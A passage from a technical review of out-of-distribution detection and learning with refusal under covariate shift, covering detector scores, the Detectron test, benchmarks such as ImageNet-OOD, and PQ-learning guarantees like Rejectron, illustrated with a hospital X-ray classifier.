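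It is less clear that having the right features makes a prediction correct. Valentin and colleagues compared their best network, which started from a pretrained model, with one trained from scratch. Both placed about 80% of their weight on task-relevant features, and the difference was within the noise. Yet the network trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels. A feature could also pass the test for relevance by accident. For example, if all the image sources showed clear skies, a feature that responds to clear skies would pass.

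### The conservative reply

A defender of the conservative rule can accept all of these results and still reject the new scanner's images. Guérin and colleagues say that a monitor's performance at catching errors is easy to compute from labelled data, but the measurement then covers only images that somebody has already tested.

Validating a monitor on bright, blurred and sketched images shows only how well it works on those kinds of images. Neither the monitor nor the classifier has been tested on images from the new scanner, so it is uncertain how accurate the classifier will be there and whether the monitor will catch its mistakes. The monitor's output therefore adds no evidence about the classifier's accuracy on the new scanner.

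There is also some evidence that monitors get worse when they are most needed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which uncertainty estimates from every method tested got consistently worse as covariate shift increased. The runway monitor that missed nearly all the errors under heavy noise is an extreme case of the same problem.

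This reply justifies refusing unfamiliar inputs, but it gives no reason to trust familiar ones, such as the traffic sign that the model failed to learn in Hodge and colleagues' example. A hospital that acts on it should therefore put a model-specific monitor behind the OOD detector, as Dario and colleagues recommend. The detector removes clearly unfamiliar images, and the second monitor checks the rest more finely. Adding the second monitor reduces missed errors but doesn't reverse any of the detector's false refusals.

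### Tests for harmful covariate shift

With a new scanner, the hospital soon has a batch of images and can check whether the batch as a whole is a problem. Testing for any difference from the training data would be a poor way to check, because a difference that is easy to detect may barely affect accuracy. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then blacked out the corners of the test images. Accuracy fell only from 98.48% to 98.09%, because the digits are in the middle, but a simple test on the average brightness of ten images from each set detected the change about 98% of the time.

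A model can also get inputs wrong when they look familiar. Ginsberg trained a network to detect heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Plots of the nine variables looked similar for the two groups, but the network's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

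Ginsberg's definition of harmful covariate shift relies on disagreement between models. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. The shift is harmful if there is a set of models that all do well on P, each with an average loss of at most α, but for which

Pr(some two models disagree on x, x from Q) > Pr(some two models disagree on x, x from P).

If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers for inputs from the new scanner, the training data don't determine which answers are correct.

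Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the Detectron. Given a deployed classifier and a batch of n unlabelled images, they train up to five more classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but contradict it on the batch. Each contradiction carries a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training image right. They repeat the procedure 100 times on batches of ordinary images to see how much disagreement to expect when the data hasn't changed. The test raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs.

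The Detectron can detect a shift from a small batch of inputs. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, the recommended version detected the shift in 97% of trials with batches of ten, against 42% for the best competing method. On the heart disease records, it detected the shift in 45% of trials with ten patients and 100% with fifty. A subtler shift between two versions of the same collection of everyday images was harder to detect, with rates of 35% for ten images and 92% for fifty.

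All three shifts in these experiments lowered performance, so the results show that the test detects harmful shifts but give little indication of how often it would raise no alarm on harmless ones. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to batches from the original distribution. The test also depends on the choice of model family. Models that are too simple can't disagree even when they are all wrong, and very flexible ones can disagree about almost anything.

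*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier tests, including ones based on disagreement, for offering no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts. These tests also need access to the training data after deployment, which a hospital that bought its classifier may not have. The paper proposes another disagreement-based monitor to address both problems, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change.

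Other researchers define harm as a loss of performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tables of data, calls a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than chance could plausibly explain. With 1,280 samples, the threshold is a drop of about 4.8 percentage points. This is a sensible way to score detectors, but a drop below the threshold can still matter. If the X-ray classifier's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the shift would count as benign, even though the hospital's limit was 2%.

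*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead compares the model's normal loss with its average loss since monitoring began, and limits the rate of false alarms. An average over the whole period can be slow to reflect a change. If the error rate is 1% for 900 days and then 5% for 100 days, the average is only 1.4%.

A hospital can use a batch test to decide whether to keep using the classifier with the new scanner. The test can't pick out the one photograph of a cat in an otherwise ordinary batch, and the first patients may already have their results when the alarm goes off. An alarm can also lead to worse care for some people. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm for people with darker skin. They warn that if one hospital withdraws a model that others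 keep, patients there may receive worse care, and that such tests are no excuse for failing to collect more diverse data.

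## How do detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs, and where do they fail?

To screen single images, the hospital needs a detector. Most detectors take their score from the classifier itself, which saves training a second model.

A neural network classifies an image x in two steps. It first converts the image into a list of numbers called features, h(x), which record the patterns it has learned to look for. Its final layer then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, z_c(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

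p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)).

### Scores from outputs and features

Papers call the highest class probability, max_c p_c(x), the maximum softmax probability. It depends only on the differences between logits, so a two-class network gives 0.88 for logits of 10 and 8 and also for logits of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the information about size:

s(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c(x)).

It is 10.1 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. It helps if unfamiliar images activate the network's features only weakly and so produce small logits.

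Distance scores use the features instead. For the Mahalanobis score, engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little. A nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from h(x) to the features of the k-th closest training image. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the system has to store the training features.

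Output and distance scores can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier uses two features to distinguish lung conditions A and B. Training images of A cluster around (2, 0) and those of B around (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance. Only the first feature, h₁, separates the conditions, and the logits are 2h₁ for A and −2h₁ for B.

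| Image | Features | Maximum probability | Energy score | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray of condition A | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Hazy X-ray, either A or B | (0.1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Photograph of a cat | (3, 6) | 0.99999 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Disease missing from training | (2.2, 0.3) | 0.9998 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

About 95% of ordinary images lie within a distance of 2.45, and about 95% have a maximum probability above 0.85. With these thresholds, the distance detector rejects the cat and accepts the hazy X-ray, while the probability detector does the reverse. The energy detector also fails to reject the cat, because logits grow as an image moves away from the boundary between A and B, even far beyond the training data. All three detectors accept the missing disease, whose features happen to resemble those of condition A.

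### Density and reconstruction

Some detectors don't use the classifier. One kind uses a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of ordinary images, and rejects images with a low density. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It gives an image x the score −‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt image, on the assumption that the network will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Lu and colleagues describe newer versions that corrupt an image and restore it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators.

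In principle, these detectors suit the conservative rule well. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) defined the task almost exactly as the rule does and pointed out that this definition lets the detector use a different model from the classifier. In their experiments, simple methods such as nearest neighbours worked as well as elaborate ones on very small images. As the images became larger and more realistic, the accuracy of the methods they tested fell quickly towards chance.

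### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Another approach is to show the classifier some unfamiliar images during training and teach it to be unsure about them. This is called outlier exposure. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

L = E_train[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)].

The first term gets smaller as the classifier gives a higher probability to the correct label y of a training image x. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, for an outlier x′. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

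Outlier exposure normally uses a large collection of images checked for overlap with the training classes. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, instead use a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar unlabelled images from the setting where the model will operate. Training on this mixture lowers the classifier's confidence on familiar images too, but the first term of the loss pushes it back up.

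If a familiar image is equally common in the training data and the unlabelled mixture, the loss is smallest when the output is a weighted average of the true label, with weight 1, and the uniform distribution, with weight λ. With λ = 0.5, the value Choi and colleagues normally use, the X-ray classifier with 10 findings gives the correct finding a probability of (1 + 0.5/10)/1.5 = 0.70. An unfamiliar image appears only in the unlabelled mixture, so every finding gets 0.10. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 on the highest probability therefore separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

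Choi and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists under certain conditions. The training must nearly minimise the loss, the labels must contain no noise, the learned function must be smooth, and the familiar and unfamiliar images must not overlap. The result covers only unfamiliar images close to those in the mixture, so it says nothing about a kind of image that nobody collected. (The next section deals with guarantees more generally.)

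Their experiments show the same dependence. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method detected images from four other collections with an average AUROC of over 0.99, compared with 0.81 for outlier exposure. But the unlabelled mixture contained images from the same collections as the test. When they trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other half as new, the AUROC was about 0.74, slightly below the 0.75 from plain maximum probability. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. In the equivalent test on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, however, the method raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81.

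A hospital that already has unlabelled images from its new scanner could use this method, but it would then nearly have the data for a proper validation. The evidence is less encouraging for unforeseen changes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.

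They also found that outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for most users, but under the conservative rule it matters only for shifted images that the detector accepts, because the system refuses the rest.

### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Every score in the X-ray table accepted images of the missing disease. Li and colleagues argue that such failures occur because detectors don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Output scores measure uncertainty about its label, and distance scores measure whether its features are atypical. Training doesn't favour features that separate the training classes from everything else, because such features don't improve the classifier's accuracy.

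To demonstrate this, they trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. People easily tell cats from dogs, so the images contain the necessary information, but the network did not need it to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

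A tiny classifier with three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network and each of three OOD datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the network's features for images labelled as ordinary or OOD. No real detector has this advantage. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't fully separate new ordinary images from new OOD ones, and they call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

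That name is a little too strong, because a linear oracle can draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better with the same features. The error also applies only to detectors that use the network's final features, so a detector that works from the pixels might still succeed. But the gap between real detectors and the oracle shows how much usable information the detectors fail to use.

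Much of this waste comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, on ordinary and OOD features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

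In practice, an engineer can't select these directions without examples of the inputs the detector will receive. In one case, the directions that helped to detect one OOD dataset made it harder to detect the other two. A hospital that tuned its detector to recognise photographs of animals might therefore make it worse at detecting an unknown lung disease.

Output scores have a different problem, which is that a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is unsure which label to give them, and output scores separated these images from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also often confident about images of striped textures, a class they had never seen, and the scores detected these about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets,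 a maximum-probability threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images. The problem also occurs with text. When a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, every output score tested accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection based on image captions.

### Larger models, ensembles and generative models

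Larger models detect unfamiliar inputs better. With maximum probability as the score, a standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset described below, while DINOv2, the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, accepted 56%. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned its features from internet-scale data. But its oracle still had an error of more than 5%, and the best real detector did considerably worse than the oracle. Combining output and distance scores helped on some datasets but not consistently.

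Another approach is to train several networks and reject images on which they disagree. Such an ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar images can still appear. They fitted the final layer of a network to three classes while estimating the uncertainty in its weights, and found that detection of unfamiliar images got worse as they added ordinary images to the training data.

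This argument is less convincing for large networks than for a single layer. With enough X-rays from the old scanner, the data will eventually determine the best weights of a simple linear classifier. Very flexible networks can agree on all of those X-rays and still disagree on X-rays from the new scanner, and the Detectron test relies on this. An ensemble is still not guaranteed to disagree where it should, since networks trained in the same way may all mistake the same dog for a cat.

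Density models learn p(x) directly, but whether x is more likely to be OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with one number per input. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far below zero gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers.

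The terrible model does better only because the OOD inputs happen to be larger. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. The example therefore shows that the best score depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, not that bad density models are better in general. Choosing features is difficult for the same reason.

Something similar happens with real images. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of ImageNet features, its detection of new classes improved steadily. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did badly at flagging images of textures as unfamiliar, and it could often restore these images accurately even though it had never trained on them.

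### New classes or new appearances?

A detector can score well on a benchmark for finding new classes when it is actually responding to a different style of photograph. To separate the two, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a dataset of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The images come from the larger collection that contains those 1,000 classes, so both sets were collected the same way.

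Most of the work was in removing ambiguous classes. The researchers removed "frozen dessert" because "ice cream" is a training class, and all living things because the label hierarchy omits some overlaps, such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle". They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could distinguish by eye, which ruled out pairs such as violas and violins, and another six hours checking for mislabelled images.

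They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives some of the resulting AUROC values for separating new classes, first from ordinary photographs and then from sketches of known classes.

| Detector | Ordinary photograph above new class | Sketch of known class above new class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
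| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.59 | 0.26 |

ViM had beaten maximum probability by 4.3 percentage points on an earlier benchmark. That advantage disappeared on this one, where no detector beat maximum probability by more than one point. The second column shows that every detector in the table usually scores a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class, and this tendency is stronger in the newer detectors.

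Changes less obvious than a switch from photographs to sketches can also affect a detector. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had classified correctly. The network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but the detector ViM ranked the zoomed photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of the new-class images, down from 99% before the zoom.

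They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have no training distribution, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. It was about 0.5 on new classes, but the detectors tended to rank blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of a detector's response to covariate shift therefore comes from simple properties of the image, which can make a shifted image score as either more or less familiar.

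### What this means for the conservative rule

The conservative rule rejects both sketches and images from new classes, so the first column of the table matters more than the second. Even the best detector in that column has an AUROC of about 0.8, so it rates a new-class image as more familiar than an ordinary one in about a fifth of random pairs.

The order also matters when the hospital adjusts its threshold. Suppose the detector ranks ordinary X-rays first, those showing the missing disease second and those from the new scanner last. If doctors complain about too many refusals and the hospital lowers the threshold, most of the newly accepted images will show the missing disease, which the classifier always gets wrong. Images from the new scanner will be accepted last, even though the classifier might read many of them correctly.

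Better classifiers may make covariate shift harder to detect. Li and colleagues point out that designers try to keep a network's output the same when an image is shifted, noisy or from another hospital. The more the designers succeed, the less the output contains of the information that a conservative detector needs. The results on sketches show that current networks are far from this level of invariance, but the goals of stable classification and shift detection still conflict.

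A hospital could avoid the conflict by using separate detectors for new equipment and unknown diseases. A check on the raw image or the scanner's records can detect new equipment without using the classifier. Detecting an unknown disease requires features that describe anatomy well, including anatomy the classifier doesn't need for its labels. Large pretrained networks are the most plausible source of such features, although they may not have learned features suited to specialised images.

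### Results on current benchmarks

OpenOOD, the most common standard benchmark, pairs four sets of ordinary images (two of small images and two versions of ImageNet) with near and far OOD datasets. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that OpenOOD uses the same data splits and trained networks for every detector. Newer suites cover medical and industrial images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural photographs, so the paper had to search for new settings on each suite.

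In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD's software to test 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, each trained differently. No detector was best for all of them. Detection tended to improve with the network's accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original version, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Beyond that point, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to modern training techniques, such as blending pairs of images, which compress the features and make ordinary and OOD images overlap more. A hospital that retrains its classifier should therefore test the detector again, even if the classifier has improved.

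Shafaei and colleagues showed in 2019 that a detector's test results are too optimistic when it is fitted and tested on the same OOD dataset, even with different images. They recommended fitting on one dataset and testing on another. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports the same problem for detectors that combine scores from several layers of a network. Across a series of such methods, results improved on the dataset used for fitting but not on datasets held out entirely. The more common practice of tuning a single constant on a benchmark's validation set did not inflate results.

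The hardest recent test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Of these, 655 clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did belong to a known class, and the annotators couldn't settle on a label for the other 980.

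Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images. Every combination of model and detector they tried then accepted at least 51% of the 655 images. The lowest rate among ordinary classifiers was 64.4%, from a very large pretrained network with a variant of the Mahalanobis score. The best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%.

These images are also a problem for the data-distribution definition. They were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, and the training set presumably contains similar mistakes. Read literally, the conservative rule would let the model answer them, although it can't do so correctly. A hospital's archive could likewise contain a few X-rays of an unlisted disease mislabelled "pneumonia", and a perfect detector of distribution shift would then not reject another one.

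### Models pretrained on the web

Many recent detectors use CLIP or similar vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned web images to match pictures with words. They can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. A detector called NegLabel also compares it with a pool of unrelated words. If a(x, t) is the similarity between an image and a text, on an exponential scale, the score is

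s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t)).

If the X-ray system were given an image of a cat, words about animals would match it much better than the names of lung conditions, so the score would be close to zero. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, because the model has learned about far more than the classes it has to distinguish.

A detector's results vary greatly with the test. According to *OODD* (2025), NegLabel accepted only 1.9% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, when ImageNet was the ordinary data. Rozumnyi and colleagues included NegLabel in their tests, where every method accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar images. CLIP-based detectors also failed on an industrial task with almonds in *ICONIC-444* (2026), which concludes that such models can't be a universal solution because some specialised images lie outside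 their pretraining data.

The good results may partly reflect the models' pretraining data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that pretraining exposes CLIP to many classes that benchmarks treat as OOD. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect in networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD. These networks were much better at detecting those classes, though their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

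The same uncertainty affects claims about robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, say it is unclear whether web-scale models have become better at handling distorted images or were trained on the same distortions. They designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to these models. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on them, which suggests that at least some of the robustness is real. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) instead tests only combinations of concepts that don't occur in the pretraining data. This requires access to that data, which users of many commercial models don't have.

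For these models, "training distribution" could mean the web-scale pretraining data, the smaller labelled set that adapts the model to a task, or just the list of class names. If it means the pretraining data, the conservative rule would refuse very little, because the photograph of a cat would be familiar and images from the new scanner might be too. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) instead compares how well different pretrained models recognise the same concepts, which is closer to defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each model.

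A hospital refuses images from the new scanner because it has no evidence of the classifier's accuracy on them. A few similar images in the pretraining data don't provide that evidence. This suggests defining the familiar distribution more practically, as the one from which the hospital drew its test images, even if that excludes some images familiar to the pretrained model.

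## What can be guaranteed about a model that refuses?

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that the challenge is to keep errors and refusals low at the same time. A hospital can guarantee either one alone, since a classifier that refuses every X-ray never misreads one, and a classifier that answers everything never refuses. Benchmark results can't show whether a classifier will keep both low on images from a new scanner, because they cover only the kinds of image that somebody tested.

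### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed limiting errors on the new inputs and refusals on the familiar ones. Their learner receives n labelled inputs from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a new distribution Q, which can be anything. It returns a classifier h and a region S, and the model answers h(x) if x is in S and refuses otherwise. If f(x) is the correct answer, the two quantities to limit are

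rej_P = Pr(x ∉ S), for x from P,

err_Q = Pr(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)), for x from Q.

A PQ learner limits the sum of two rates: how often it rejects inputs from the training distribution P, and how often it accepts and misclassifies inputs from the test distribution Q. Given enough data, it keeps this sum below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P and Q are.

The main result assumes that each input has one of two possible answers, such as "normal" or "abnormal", and that the correct answer is the same under P and Q. It also assumes that the correct rule f belongs to a known class C of classifiers, and that C has a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, since no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle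 one.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues achieves rej_P ≤ ε\* and err_Q ≤ 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals and δ = 5%, 10,000 inputs of each kind guarantee at most 13% refusals on P and 26% errors on Q. Reducing these bounds to 1% and 2% takes about 2.5 million inputs of each kind. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the bound on refusals stays above 100% until n reaches about 160 million. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee is possible, but it doesn't provide a usable bound for a hospital with a large neural network.

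Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning with P = Q achieves d/n. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

The term err_Q counts errors as a share of all new inputs, including refused ones. If err_Q is 2% but the model answers only 4% of the new scanner's images, half of its answers are wrong.

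### Refusing where classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with an unknown interval on a line. Suppose a drug works only at doses between a and b. In the training data it worked at 4, 5 and 6 mg and failed at 1, 2, 8 and 9 mg. The lower limit a must be between 2 and 4, and the upper limit b between 6 and 8. A model that refuses to answer for doses in those two gaps and answers for all others makes no errors, whichever doses people ask about.

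This model answers "fails" for a dose of 100 mg, far outside the training data, where the conservative rule would refuse. The guarantee allows an answer because it assumes that the effective doses form a single interval. If the drug worked again at 100 mg, the model would be wrong.

If the drug failed at every dose in the training data, the effective interval could lie in any gap between those doses. The model refuses any gap that contains more than k unlabelled inputs and answers "fails" elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the model makes at most k errors on those inputs. Without the unlabelled inputs, the learner would have no basis for choosing which gaps to refuse and would have to refuse them all.

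The algorithm, called Rejectron, does something similar for any class C:

1. Train h to make as few errors as possible on the labelled inputs.
2. Find a classifier c in C that agrees with h on the training inputs but contradicts it on as many of the still-accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If c contradicts h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, refuse every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

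Each round refuses more than a share ε of the new sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The limit on errors holds because the correct rule f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm couldn't have stopped. The limit on refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training input, so it is unlikely to refuse many inputs from P that it hasn't seen. Ginsberg and colleagues based the Detectron, their test for harmful shift in a whole batch, on this algorithm.

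A second version, URejectron, does not use the training labels. It looks for any two classifiers in C that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many new ones, and refuses the inputs on which they differ. It would refuse a cluster of doses around 100 mg, so it is closer to the conservative rule. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that it may refuse inputs unnecessarily.

One experiment tested a simplified URejectron on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained on eight lower-case letters. In one test, half of the new inputs were capitals. In the other, half were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misclassified, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, URejectron had low error and refusal rates in both tests. SelectiveNet, a leading method that sets its rule for refusing without access to the new inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% in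 the first test and 76.8% in the second. An adversary can defeat such methods by finding one accepted mistake and repeating it. URejectron can detect the resulting cluster, but only if it has those inputs before it answers.

### Why refusals on new inputs have no fixed limit

The hospital would also like to know how many of the new scanner's images the model will refuse. No general limit exists, because the new images may have nothing in common with the training data, in which case refusing all of them may be the only safe policy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a relative limit instead:

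rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If 10% of the hospital's images come from the new scanner and the rest are as before, TV is at most 0.1, so the model refuses at most 10 percentage points more than usual. But if Q contains only the new scanner's images and that scanner prints its serial number in the corner of each one, TV is 1 and the limit is useless, though the model might still answer most of those images. A second result applies where the distributions overlap. Inputs that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P contribute at most Λ · rej_P to the refusal rate.

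Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best classifier in C is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors on the new inputs and refusals on the familiar ones will both be below √(η/8). With η = 1%, that bound is 3.5%, which is above the hospital's 2% limit on errors.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron also assumes that the best classifier in C can be found for any set of labels, which can take impossibly long even for simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for a guarantee that needs less computation. Their learner either rejects the new distribution entirely or accepts it and returns a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on it. The learner must accept with high probability when the input distribution has not changed, so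 it cannot simply reject every time.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k measurements. If the new inputs have nearly the same moments as P, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together under P. Their squared difference is also a polynomial, so matching moments keep its average small under Q too.

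The method is practical only for small k and few measurements. A 100-by-100 image has about 50 million products of two pixels and about 400 trillion of four. The proofs also require P to be a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and X-ray pixels don't follow one. If no single rule in the class fits both the old and the new data, some extra error is unavoidable.

A learner of this kind may reject a whole batch because of a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, and the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several simple classes. These learners search for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average for the new inputs than under P, and refuse the inputs where the polynomial takes extreme values. With polynomials of degree one, this means finding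 directions in which the new data are unusually spread out. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise trains a classifier by polynomial regression before choosing which inputs to refuse.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that judging a whole batch is no easier than judging each image when nothing is known about P or Q. If a batch learner rejects, it has told the two distributions apart, which gives a slight clue about where any single input came from. They amplify such clues by dividing the inputs into regions where either the batch learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one distribution. Refusing inputs in the regions that consist almost entirely of new inputs gives a PQ learner.

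The equivalence means that known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to batches. Even halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold, probably have no fast learner of either kind without assumptions about P. The same paper shows that this obstacle disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the new data. A hospital could ask radiologists to label the X-rays the learner chooses, although real diagnoses are unlikely to follow a halfspace.

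### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Each decision a robot makes affects what it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to robots that imitate an expert. The learner receives recordings of the expert's observations and actions in the training environment, but only the observations from the new one. For a self-driving car, the new observations might be dashcam videos from another city, without the steering commands.

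The SeqRejectron algorithm collects all the policies in a given class that match the expert's recorded actions. It runs one of them, uses a few others as validators, and stops the robot as soon as any validator would act differently. In the basic version, where each policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the robot rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

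A few validators are enough, by symmetry. If we draw K validators and one more policy at random from the same pool, the extra policy has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of disagreeing before any validator does, which is 5% with 19 validators. A result from game theory extends this bound to any policy in the pool, including the expert's, provided the algorithm draws its validators from a suitable distribution.

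Applying Rejectron separately to each of H steps would require data that grows with H², whereas SeqRejectron's data requirement doesn't grow with H as long as the total possible cost of a run is bounded. But the theorem doesn't cover what happens after the stop, so a car that halts in the fast lane would still meet the guarantee.

### Learning from familiar inputs alone

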